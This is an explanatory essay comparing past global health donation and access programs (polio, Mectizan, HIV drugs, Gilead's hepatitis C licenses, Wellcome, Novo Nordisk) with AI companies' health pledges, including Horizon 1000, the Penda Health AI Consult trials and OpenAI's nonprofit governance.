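When the Indian government took over the Avahan HIV programs, 63 percent of them had their budgets cut, and about 30 percent ran short of condoms or medicines within months. Community members complained that the work had narrowed to HIV testing, and even the loss of small sums for tea and refreshments hurt morale. India was also an easy case for a handover, because its government was capable and already expanding its own HIV program. *The Avahan Transition* (Ozawa et al., 2016) found that the better-prepared programs kept up their services better.

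### The last cases of polio

More than half of the Gates Foundation's grant money to WHO has gone to polio. When the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate the disease in 1988, it paralyzed an estimated 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries. Governments reported only about 35,000 cases, so the starting figure is uncertain, but the decline since then is not disputed. India had its last wild case in 2011, and WHO's African region was certified free of wild polio in 2020. Two of the three types of wild virus no longer exist. WHO estimates that vaccination has prevented paralysis in some 20 million people.

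The World Health Assembly's deadline for eradicating polio was 2000, and by then there were fewer than 1,000 wild cases a year. The campaign has spent the 26 years since trying to eliminate the rest. It came closest in 2021, with six wild cases in the world. Pakistan and Afghanistan together had 99 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Cases persist partly because of Taliban restrictions on door-to-door vaccination and violence in Pakistan, where militants have killed more than 200 vaccinators and police guards. More money cannot easily remove either obstacle.

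Strains that descend from the oral vaccine now cause most paralysis from polio. The vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child where few are vaccinated and eventually regain the ability to paralyze. These strains paralyzed roughly 200 people in 2025, mostly in Africa. In 2016 the campaign withdrew the type 2 part of the oral vaccine, because wild type 2 had disappeared and the vaccine was the only remaining source of that virus. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 then multiplied. A review commissioned by the campaign called the change an "unqualified failure" that had left more than 3,300 children paralyzed.

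Donors have given the polio campaign more than $20 billion since 1988. Its plan for 2022 to 2029 costs $6.9 billion, or about $860 million a year. With some 240 cases in 2025, that is around $3.6 million per case, which looks hard to justify when measles still kills about 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. WHO argues that 2025 is the wrong comparison, and has warned that polio could return to 200,000 cases a year within a decade if the campaign stopped. On that assumption, the campaign costs about $4,300 for each case of paralysis prevented.

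The argument therefore depends on what the alternative to eradication is. The figure of 200,000 is a warning about what could happen if countries let vaccination lapse. A more realistic alternative is permanent control, in which routine vaccination continues and the special campaigns end. Supporters of eradication reply that control costs money forever, while eradication would eventually end most of the spending, as it did with smallpox. That argument was stronger in 2000, when eradication seemed close. Each missed deadline adds to the cost and makes the eventual saving less certain, though stopping abruptly would still be reckless.

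In late 2025 the campaign announced a 40 percent cut to its 2026 budget. Donors then pledged $1.9 billion, including $1.2 billion from the Gates Foundation. The decision whether to continue now depends heavily on one donor that has already committed to the goal.

### What the successes share

The programs with the best evidence targeted a disease that health workers could count, using a product that already worked or that scientists knew how to make. Their funding lasted for years. MenAfriVac took nine years from the first large grant to the first campaign, and Gavi has run since 2000. The hookworm campaign closed after about five years with its work unfinished. Governments did most of the delivery with their own clinics and staff. The Gates Foundation depends on this. Its *How We Work* explains that, apart from its support for a core set of global health institutions, its investments are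 time-limited and others take over long-term delivery.

These advantages don't guarantee success, since the polio campaign had all of them and still has not reached its target. The pattern may also partly reflect what can be measured. Evaluators can show a large effect only where there is something to count, and funders who like clear results choose programs that can produce them. Money for nurses' salaries or clean water may have done just as much good without a measurable result that anyone could attribute to it.

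Results were weaker where the product was unproven or the task was to change how people work. In 2014 Bill Gates admitted that he had been naive about how long his foundation's Grand Challenges grants for new inventions would take to produce anything useful. The foundation also paid for a randomized trial of coaching staff to follow a WHO safety checklist in 120 birth facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. After two months, coached staff carried out 73 percent of the recommended steps, against 42 percent in the uncoached group. Yet about 15 percent of births in both groups ended in death or a serious complication. The coaching may have failed to improve outcomes because the facilities lacked the skills or equipment to treat a mother who was bleeding.

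### Which promised AI gains fit

Screening for a known disease fits the pattern well. Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and drugs cure most of the patients it helps find. A health ministry can count the cases the software finds and the patients who finish treatment. The OpenAI Foundation's program on Alzheimer's disease, which Mahajan and Trefethen date to April 2026, fits less well because nobody has a cure to deliver. It resembles the Grand Challenges more than Gavi, and it may take as long to produce results.

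Broad prosperity does not fit at all. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, lists faster medical breakthroughs, better services and higher productivity among AI's potential benefits in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). A pledge on this scale specifies no product, date or starting point, and a comparison group would be hard to find because people almost everywhere are getting AI at about the same time. Researchers could not find the effect of a hookworm campaign on Southern incomes even with a known start date, a map of the infection and complete census records. If incomes rise over the next decade, AI developers will be able to claim credit, but economists will struggle to estimate how much of the increase was due to them.

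### Hepatitis C as a test

The OpenAI Foundation has also made a much more specific promise about hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver and in the United States spreads mainly through shared needles. Current drugs cure more than 95 percent of patients in eight to 12 weeks (Smith 2026, *Why do we still let hepatitis C kill thousands every year?*). Yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated, writes Anna Makanju, the Foundation's head of civil society and philanthropy, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*.

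The OpenAI Foundation is giving $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a group of health organizations, for a program called Breakthroughs to Follow-Through. AI tools will help care teams find patients who have dropped out of care, pull their records together and decide where limited staff should go first. The program starts in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* reports that four more jurisdictions will follow within six months and that the program aims to "at least double" cure rates over two years.

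That target needs a definition. Nobody can double a drug's 95 percent success rate, so the program must mean the number or the share of infected people who get cured. A state could double its yearly cures from a very low base and still leave most patients untreated. The cleanest measure would be the number of people whose blood tests show the virus is gone, divided by an estimate of everyone infected, including those never diagnosed. The coalition would have to publish each state's starting figure before work begins, which Avahan's evaluators could not do.

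Hepatitis C cure rates could rise or fall regardless of the program. Congress is considering the Cure Hepatitis C Act of 2026, which would pay for a national strategy and might raise cure rates in all 50 states. Medical Daily's *The U.S. Was on Track to Eliminate Hepatitis C by 2030* (2026) reports that federal cuts are threatening testing and treatment in California, and similar cuts elsewhere could lower cure rates. If that happened in Alabama, a program that held the state's rate steady might have succeeded even though it appeared to fail. The coalition's promised evaluation could account for these outside changes by comparing its states with similar ones outside the program.

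It will be harder to find out whether AI made the difference, because the $100 million will also pay for technical help and expertise in running such programs. If cures double, much of the improvement could come from a nurse with time to telephone patients. The coalition could test this by giving every participating clinic the same extra money and staff and choosing at random which ones get the AI tools first. The rest would get them a year later. The Uttar Pradesh trial is a reason to judge the tools mainly by patients cured, and only secondarily by records reviewed or calls made.

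Earlier efforts suggest that the tools alone will not solve every problem. Louisiana signed a flat-fee deal for the drugs in 2019, which largely removed the price per patient as an obstacle, but it still has enough untreated people to need this program. *What the US Can Learn From Global HCV Elimination* (Ward, 2026) finds that the United States lags behind comparable countries in prevention for people who inject drugs. Without clean needles, some of these patients will catch the virus again after being cured. Speakers at an October conference called elimination a "political commitment challenge" (IDSA Reporter, *Hepatitis C elimination a 'political commitment challenge'*, 2026).

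The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which has worked on hepatitis C in poorer countries, reached a similar view in *Lessons from a decade of progress* (2026). It concludes that outside money can start a national program, but that the countries that made the program a priority and spent their own money on it made the most progress. It adds that keeping a program running costs less than rebuilding one. The four states could therefore agree now on who will pay for the outreach staff when the two years end. Avahan's first handover shows the risk of starting that discussion only a month or two before the funding changes hands.

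## Company-run access programs, from donated drugs to AI credits

Foundations and governments buy most of the drugs and vaccines they hand out in poor countries. Sometimes the manufacturer runs the program itself and gives its product away or sells it cheaply to people it selects. An AI developer that offers clinics free use of its models does much the same, so these programs are the closest precedent for its pledge. Three of them turned out very differently, largely because the companies set different terms for who could have the drug, what it cost, how long the offer lasted and what would end it.

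### Merck's river blindness pill

Blackflies that breed along fast rivers spread the worm that causes river blindness. Its larvae live under the skin, where they cause severe itching, and can eventually cause blindness. In the 1980s Merck, an American drug company, showed that ivermectin, which it already sold for livestock, killed the larvae in people too. Merck knew that the people who most needed the drug could not pay for it, according to *Medicine donation programmes supporting the global drive*, and it found no government or aid agency willing to buy it for them. In 1987 it promised to donate the drug, under the name Mectizan, to everyone who needed it for as long as they needed it.

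Merck has kept that promise for 39 years. It passed five billion donated treatments in 2025, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026). *Implications of global health funding patterns* reports that Merck has shipped more than 14 billion tablets to 62 countries and territories, and that the program reaches over 300 million people a year.

By early 2025, after almost four decades of donated Mectizan, WHO had verified only five countries as free of river blindness: Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Guatemala and Niger, the first in Africa. The drug kills the larvae but not the adult worms, which can live for more than ten years, so nearly everyone in an affected area has to keep taking it until the worms die out. If the supply stopped before then, the disease would come back.

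Merck's donation also depended on other people's work. *Growth, Challenges, and Solutions over 25 Years of Mectizan* (Lawrence, Sodahlon and colleagues, 2015) reports that no system for distributing the drug existed when the program began. Health ministries, charities and more than 190,000 communities now take part in the program, while Merck pays to make the tablets and ship them to the port, according to *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs*. Niger had a head start because a WHO program had been killing blackfly larvae there since the 1970s, according to IAPB, an alliance of eye health organizations. WHO and Niger therefore share credit with Merck for the elimination.

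Merck gave up some control over how countries use the drug. In 1988 it set up an independent committee of seven experts to advise on safe and effective use, according to *The Mectizan® Donation Program*, and the committee held its 75th meeting in June 2026. Merck also has little control over when its commitment ends. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* lists its supply for river blindness as unlimited until the disease is gone, and WHO decides when a country has reached that point.

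The pledge has probably lasted 39 years because it costs Merck much less than it appears. Merck values each tablet at $1.50, which would make 14 billion tablets worth $21 billion, but generic ivermectin sells for a small fraction of that price. Merck had already recovered its research costs from farmers and pet owners, and it lost no sales by giving the drug to people who could not have bought it. In return it got tax deductions and one of the best reputations in the industry. The gift is no less useful to a farmer in Niger for this, but Merck's experience suggests that companies can more easily sustain gifts that cost them little and benefit them too.

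Unlimited promises are unusual even among companies that give a lot away. Merck has been more careful with a newer use of Mectizan, which it also donates for lymphatic filariasis, another worm disease, which causes severe swelling of the limbs. In countries without river blindness, it caps this donation at 100 million treatments a year and has extended it only through 2030, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *Report from the InterAmerican Conference on Onchocerciasis XXXV*. Johnson & Johnson's donation of deworming tablets also has a yearly limit and runs through 2030.

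### HIV drugs and Cipla's offer

Merck handled its HIV drugs quite differently. By 2000, a combination of three drugs had turned HIV in rich countries from a fatal infection into a manageable one. The treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and about 25 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had the virus. In May 2000, Merck and four other companies joined UN agencies in the Accelerating Access Initiative, which offered discounts to poor countries.

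The companies set the terms, requiring each government to draw up a treatment plan and then negotiate with them, and they kept many of the prices confidential. Senegal reached the first agreement, in October 2000. The agreement cut the price by up to 90%, but a year of treatment still cost two to three times the average Senegalese person's annual income.

In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, offered the three-drug combination to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year and to governments for $600. It could do this because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. Within weeks the brand-name companies announced much deeper price cuts.

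| Date | Offer | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Brand-name drugs before the discounts | More than $10,000 |
| October 2000 | Discounted brand-name drugs in Senegal | $1,000–1,800 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, to governments | $600 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, to Médecins Sans Frontières | $350 |
| October 2003 | Generic makers, in a deal with the Clinton Foundation | About $140 |
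| 2017 | Generic makers, for a newer and better three-in-one pill | About $75 |
| 2023 | The same pill, bought through the Global Fund | Under $45 |

The companies had a point when they argued that price was not the main obstacle, because countries without clinics and laboratories could not use the drugs safely at any price. At the end of 2002, almost two years after Cipla's offer, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, out of more than four million who needed it. The number on treatment rose quickly only after the Global Fund and the US government's AIDS program began to pay.

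But the price determined how many people that money could treat. More than 30 million people worldwide now take HIV drugs. Treating them at $10,000 a person would cost over $300 billion a year, several times what all donors spend on global health. At $45 a person, it costs about $1.4 billion. Donors probably would not have started programs on this scale at the prices Senegal negotiated in 2000.

The discounts let the companies show that they were responding to the epidemic while keeping their patents and their prices in rich countries. Merck had no rich-country market to protect for its river blindness pill, but it did for its HIV drugs, since a very low price in Senegal gave American patients and politicians reason to ask why Americans were paying so much more. A competitor the companies had not invited eventually forced the price down.

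### The countries on Gilead's list

Gilead, an American company, tried to include such competitors in its own program. In December 2013 it began selling sofosbuvir, the first of the highly effective hepatitis C pills, for $84,000 per 12-week course in the United States. Nine months later it licensed seven Indian manufacturers, including Cipla, to make the drug for 91 developing countries. The manufacturers could set their own prices and paid Gilead a 7 percent royalty.

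This was far better than the HIV discounts, and it came within a year of the drug's launch in the United States. Competition among the manufacturers then lowered prices, and by 2022 a full course of sofosbuvir with a second drug cost as little as $60. Gilead could fairly say that the 91 countries had more than 100 million people with hepatitis C, 54 percent of the world's total.

The list left out most of the larger middle-income countries, including China, Brazil, Mexico, Turkey, Thailand, Malaysia and Ukraine. They had many poor patients, but also enough wealthier patients and health insurers to be worth selling to. A laborer in Thailand could be poorer than an office worker in India and still have no legal access to the cheap version. Georgia was off the list too, but Gilead gave it the drugs free from 2015 as part of a national elimination program. Gilead decided which of these countries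 paid full price, which paid less and which paid nothing.

Gilead expanded the list of countries covered by its license when a government pushed. In August 2017, as Malaysia prepared to override the patent, Gilead added it to the list along with Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus. Malaysia overrode the patent anyway the next month, and its health ministry arranged treatment with generic drugs for about $300 a course. Smaller countries with less capacity to fight a patent could not make a comparable threat. Gilead could argue, perhaps correctly, that without profits from middle-income countries it would have had less reason to license the drug at all.

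The licenses also made patent disputes less likely, because Indian manufacturers that might have fought Gilead's patents now earned money by accepting them. In return, the manufacturers agreed to limits on where they could sell. Merck could offer its drug to everyone affected by the disease, whereas Gilead chose which countries to include. The people who would have gained most from a different list of countries had no part in writing it.

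### Two AI programs and their terms

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI began a partnership called Horizon 1000 in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they will provide $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The program starts in Rwanda. Cullinan (2026), in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, cited remarks by Bill Gates at Davos that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow.

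Rwanda is a sensible place to start, partly because about 97 percent of its population has access to the internet. But choosing places by internet access puts the neediest clinics last. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, warned at the same event that many African clinics have no internet connection and some have no electricity. The Global Fund has spent $170 million over four years on AI for a single task, reading X-rays for tuberculosis, in places that often have no radiologist, including mobile clinics for Sudanese refugees in Chad. That is more than three times the budget of Horizon 1000.

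Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, wants better forecasts of which medicines will run out and a tool to help more than 60,000 community health workers diagnose malaria, which makes up about 70 percent of their cases. Horizon 1000's headline target is a number of clinics. Gates has said that the program will also work in communities and homes, so it may meet both requests, but a ministry that reported only the number of clinics reached would not know whether it had.

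Gates's main argument for the program is the staff shortage. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against the four that WHO recommends, and he calculates that closing the gap at the current pace would take 180 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*. Ingabire told the same Davos audience that Rwanda had set out two years earlier to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had nearly done it. The two statements can hardly both be right as they stand. If hers is closer to the truth, hiring is a real alternative to software in Rwanda, and the program's backers should have to show what the tools add to a growing workforce.

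The partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation is larger, at $200 million over four years, and looser. Most of it is for health in poorer countries, including the search for vaccines and treatments for polio, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition in pregnancy) and HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The rest is for education and raising incomes, partly in the United States. Anthropic says the work is meant for areas that markets alone will not serve. According to Quartz, the foundation provides grants, program design and expertise, and Anthropic provides usage credits and its engineers' time.

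In both programs the givers choose the countries and subjects, and one commitment ends in 2028 and the other in 2030. Neither announcement sets a price for later years. Gates said at Davos that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor", and called the $50 million "just the beginning". That is a hope about future funding, which is much weaker than Merck's promise.

The companies stand to gain more from these programs than Merck did from its donation. They may win customers, and they learn how their products perform in clinics unlike those in California. Rwanda can lower the risk of depending on one company by talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ingabire said the government was also discussing a national health data platform with Anthropic, so OpenAI already has a rival there.

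### The Penda Health studies

Horizon 1000 depends on an AI assistant improving care in ordinary African clinics. The best evidence so far comes from AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a private clinic company in Nairobi. The tool runs in the background while a clinician types notes, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

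*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked serious errors.

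| Share of visits with a serious error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The first two columns follow from the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues reported. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which is a lot for cheap software, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error.

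The benefit depended on how clinicians used the software as well as on the model. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how often they ignored the warnings compared with their peers. The 13 percent reduction was measured after these changes.

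Patients did not clearly fare better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Asking patients may also be a poor test, because those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere afterwards, possibly because they were pleased to have been given pills.

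OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who graded the notes. A later trial was more independent. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinicians at Penda's clinics and followed 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and neither it nor OpenAI had a role in the design or analysis. OpenAI had given Penda credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but only after Penda had chosen OpenAI's model.

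The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the 23 percent as a decrease in failures, but the decrease appeared only after adjustment, and the AI group's raw failure rate was slightly higher.

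The tool did no visible harm. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. But they were judging written records, which will improve if a tool prompts clinicians to write more, even if the care stays the same. The specific care measured in the trial, such as antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, did not improve.

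Neither study showed that the tool saved time, although Gates said the goal was to make health care, if possible, "twice as efficient as it is today". In the 2025 study, visits took about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. In the trial, the typical visit took 11 minutes either way. A tool that catches mistakes is worth having even if it is slow, but it does not make up for a shortage of staff.

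Failures were so rare that the trial could only have detected an effect as large as a halving of the rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who is chief AI officer at PATH, which sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. That is impractical for 16 clinics, but it comes to about 140 patients in each of Horizon 1000's 1,000 clinics. The program has to reach the clinics in some order anyway, and if the Gates Foundation and OpenAI chose that order at random, as the hepatitis C program could, they could probably answer the question by 2028. They would need more than 140 patients per clinic, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, but a busy clinic sees 140 in a few days.

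### What a credit is worth

When an AI company announces $1 million in usage credits, the figure is normally what a paying customer would be charged for the same usage. The company's own cost is the computing power, which may be cheap if its machines would otherwise stand idle, or expensive if it has to turn paying customers away. Credits that nobody uses cost it nothing. If a charity gets $10,000 in credits and spends $4,000 of them before they expire, the announced total still includes the full $10,000. Merck's valuation of its donated tablets at $1.50 each raises the same problem, although Merck had to make and ship every tablet it counted.

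The $200 million and $50 million totals each combine cash, technology and staff time, and neither announcement gives a breakdown. The mix matters a great deal to recipients, because credits are tightly earmarked even when the giver names no disease, since they can be spent only on the giver's technology.

For an assistant like Penda's, however, the model is a small part of the cost. Agweyu and colleagues put it at 4 cents per patient. Penda's 16 clinics see about 400,000 patients a year, so an average clinic would spend about $1,000 a year on the model, compared with a Horizon 1000 budget of $50,000 per clinic. For a thousand such clinics, the model would cost about $1 million a year. Patients in the AI group also spent 15 cents less on antibiotics on average, which is more than the model cost. Most of the expense is in computers, internet connections, record software and the kind of coaching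 that made the warnings work, and credits don't cover these.

The bill would be much higher for a research group that runs a model for weeks to screen vaccine candidates, or for an app that tutors millions of children every day. When the credits end, such users have to pay, switch to another supplier or stop. A company can also withdraw a model that a clinic has tested and replace it with one that behaves differently. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results apply to one version of one model, whereas ivermectin is the same drug it was in 1987.

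Merck's promise to donate its river blindness drug for "as long as needed" can end, because the disease can disappear. Clinics will always need to diagnose fevers, so an AI developer that made the same promise would be committing itself forever, and could reasonably refuse. It could make a smaller promise instead. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation could publish now what a clinic will pay per patient after 2028 and how much notice it will get before a model changes, ideally as contract terms that a health ministry could enforce.

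### Releases that outlast a program

Some of what these programs produce could outlast them. Anthropic says it will release datasets on local crops, along with tests of how well AI handles farming, teaching and health care. According to Quartz, Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, said the partnership's data on African languages would be open to all developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* argued that these releases could be the most important part of the deal, because they could improve every company's models.

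HIV drug prices fell because other manufacturers were able and legally free to make the same drugs. Open speech data could plausibly give clinics a similar choice of suppliers. If the data for a Malawian language belongs to everyone, a clinic that loses its Claude credits can turn to another developer whose model also works in that language. Someone still has to store the data, correct it and add new words, which is a small but permanent cost, and open data doesn't help a clinic that cannot afford any model.

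AI Consult is only partly open. Penda can replace OpenAI's model with another, and the full set of instructions that turns a general model into a clinical assistant is public. A health ministry could adapt those instructions to its own guidelines and run them on whichever model is cheapest. But the software that connects the model to patients' records is proprietary, and anyone who wants to use it commercially has to negotiate with Penda and its software supplier. A clinic that adopts the whole system could therefore find its records software harder to replace than its AI model. Horizon 1000 could spend part of its $50 million on an open version of the connecting software, which Rwanda's clinics could keep using after 2028, whoever supplied the model.

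## What nonprofit control of a company secures

Merck and Gilead decided who could get their drugs on easy terms, and both were most generous where it cost them least. A charity that controlled the company might do better, because its trustees could order a lower price and accept the loss. OpenAI's structure is based on this idea, and Anthropic's is based on a variation of it.

Controlling a company can give a charity money to spend on its purpose, through dividends or share sales. It can also let the charity steer the company toward decisions that serve that purpose at the expense of profit. Charities have controlled some large companies for most of a century, and they have been far better at collecting the money than at steering the companies.

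### The Wellcome Trust and AZT

Henry Wellcome left his drug company to the Wellcome Trust, which kept all of it for 50 years, then sold about a quarter of the shares to the public in 1986. In the newspaper investigation *Hard Sell*, Deer (1994) described Wellcome's will as an ingenious plan for keeping power over medicine after his death and called the resulting alliance of company and charity "the greatest single concentration of power in the history of medicine".

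In March 1987 the company's American arm, Burroughs Wellcome, won approval for AZT, sold as Retrovir, the first drug that worked against HIV. It charged $188 for 100 capsules, which reflected heavy spending to get the drug out quickly, according to the history *Pricing Retrovir*. Patients took 12 capsules a day at first, so a year's supply cost about $8,200 wholesale and around $10,000 at the pharmacy.

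About a month later, company officials answered charges of price gouging before a congressional subcommittee. Soon afterwards, 250 members of the activist group ACT UP protested on Wall Street (The Holmes Report, 1993). The company cut the price by 20 percent that December, then defended the new price for almost two years.

Pressure to cut the price returned in the summer of 1989, when trials showed that AZT also helped people with HIV who were not yet seriously ill. That meant hundreds of thousands of new customers. Anthony Fauci, who ran AIDS research at the US National Institutes of Health, urged doctors to push for a lower price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Groups Urge Firm to Lower AZT Price*. Activists boycotted the company's other products. Government lawyers considered using an 80-year-old law to have another firm make the drug, the paper reported in *Manufacturer Reduces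 Price of AZT by 20%*. On 14 September, ACT UP members got into the New York Stock Exchange, chained themselves to a balcony and unfurled a banner reading "SELL WELLCOME". Four days later the company cut the price again, to $6,400 a year (Gay in the 80s' *HIV/AIDS* (2020)).

Outside pressure explains the timing of the second cut well enough. There is no clear evidence that the Trust asked for either cut, though its trustees owned three-quarters of the company and could have replaced the directors. The protesters don't seem to have expected much of the trustees, since they aimed their banner at the investors who held the other quarter.

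The trustees could defend AZT's price by arguing that a cut would mean fewer grants to scientists. AZT brought in £213 million in a single year, according to The Independent, and the Trust spent its share of the profits on medical research, which was its purpose. English charity law also expects trustees to look after the value of what they own. But the same reasoning would apply to a price cut on any drug at any time, so in practice a charity that followed it would run its company for profit.

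A better argument for charitable ownership is that it may have helped to produce AZT. According to CNN Money (1990), the company specialized in obscure diseases, its staff proudly called it "Wellcome University", and this approach helped enormously in the search for AZT. An owner that doesn't need quick returns can tolerate such an approach. But an American scientist had first made the compound in 1964 with government money, and government laboratories helped to show that it worked against HIV.

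AZT's price mattered most in Africa, where few patients could have afforded the drug even at the reduced price. *Pricing Retrovir* finds that the American dispute over the price discouraged the company from selling AZT commercially in African countries.

The Trust then gave up control because its trustees thought it unwise to keep most of its wealth in one company. It cut its stake to about 40 percent in 1992, and in 1995 it sold the rest to Glaxo, a larger rival, in a £9 billion takeover that the company's managers did not want. The Trust now has investments worth more than £30 billion.

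The best example of Wellcome making a scientific advance freely available came in 1998, three years after the sale ended its control of a drug company. That year a private company announced that it would sequence the human genome and sell access to its database. Within days, the Trust roughly doubled its grant funding for the public project, which put its data online for anyone to use.

### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

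Observers often compare the OpenAI Foundation to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Danish foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation holds about 77 percent of the votes, because each share in its main block carries ten times the votes of a share traded on the stock market.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes forcefully in 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the United States, and its share price had fallen by more than half in little over a year. The chief executive was the first to leave, under pressure from the foundation. In October the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to replace, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. At a shareholders' meeting on 14 November the foundation elected its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to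 chair the company as well. In January 2026, when Sørensen chaired both boards, critics of OpenAI were still holding up the Danish foundation's "fully independent board" as a contrast, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

The foundation never took similar action over high drug prices. In September 2024 a US Senate committee questioned the chief executive about charging $969 a month for Ozempic when the drug cost $59 in Germany. He blamed the American middlemen who negotiate rebates, and he was partly right, since the company keeps much less than the list price. Still, the foundation could have insisted on a lower price and didn't. The company did make a large cut in November 2025, but as part of a deal with the Trump administration, eight days before the meeting that elected the new board.

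Novo Nordisk's behavior in poorer countries is harder to interpret. It promises to sell human insulin for no more than $3 a vial in 76 low- and middle-income countries. Its rivals Eli Lilly and Sanofi, which no charity controls, also run low-cost insulin programs, so the foundation's ownership may have made little difference. In 2024 Novo Nordisk stopped supplying insulin pens to South Africa's public clinics, citing limited manufacturing capacity, at a time when it could barely make enough Ozempic pens.

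The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives away more than $1 billion a year. In 2024 it joined the Gates Foundation and Wellcome in a $300 million program of research on health in poorer countries. Its statutes also require it to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business, so its purpose clearly included rescuing the company when it struggled but arguably did not include forcing down prices.

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania holds about 80 percent of the votes in the chocolate company and 28 percent of the equity, and it spends the profits on a free boarding school for poor children. In 2002 its board voted to sell the company because it worried that the school depended too much on one business. Townspeople and workers campaigned against the sale, and a court stopped it at the request of the state attorney general, who was running for governor (Bunk's *What Hershey's Century-Old Philanthropy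 Reveals About OpenAI's New $130 Billion Foundation*). The company stayed in Hershey, which probably saved many jobs. This outcome put people ahead of the sale price, but the state forced it on the charity for the sake of the town rather than the schoolchildren.

The charities that controlled Wellcome, Novo Nordisk and Hershey all intervened publicly and decisively when the value of their holding was in question, but none is known to have made its company cut a price. These are only three cases, and private pressure from trustees would leave few traces.

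### What OpenAI's nonprofit can order

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. A separate class of shares gives the foundation the right to appoint and replace all of the company's directors, so it would keep that right even if new investors diluted its 26 percent.

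The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to block the restructuring. They let it proceed after OpenAI made a series of commitments, most of them about safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

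These commitments barely cover the sharing of benefits. The ban on considering profit doesn't extend to prices, free access or how much computing power goes to poor countries. On those questions, the company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. If they decided in 2028 to stop supporting the clinics in Rwanda, they would break none of these commitments. The Foundation could replace them with directors who disagreed, but most of the Foundation's board members are also directors of the company.

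In January 2026, all but one of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI had promised that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* later counted nine shared directors out of eleven, which leaves exactly the promised minimum of two. Two directors can have an objection recorded in the minutes, but they can't outvote the other nine.

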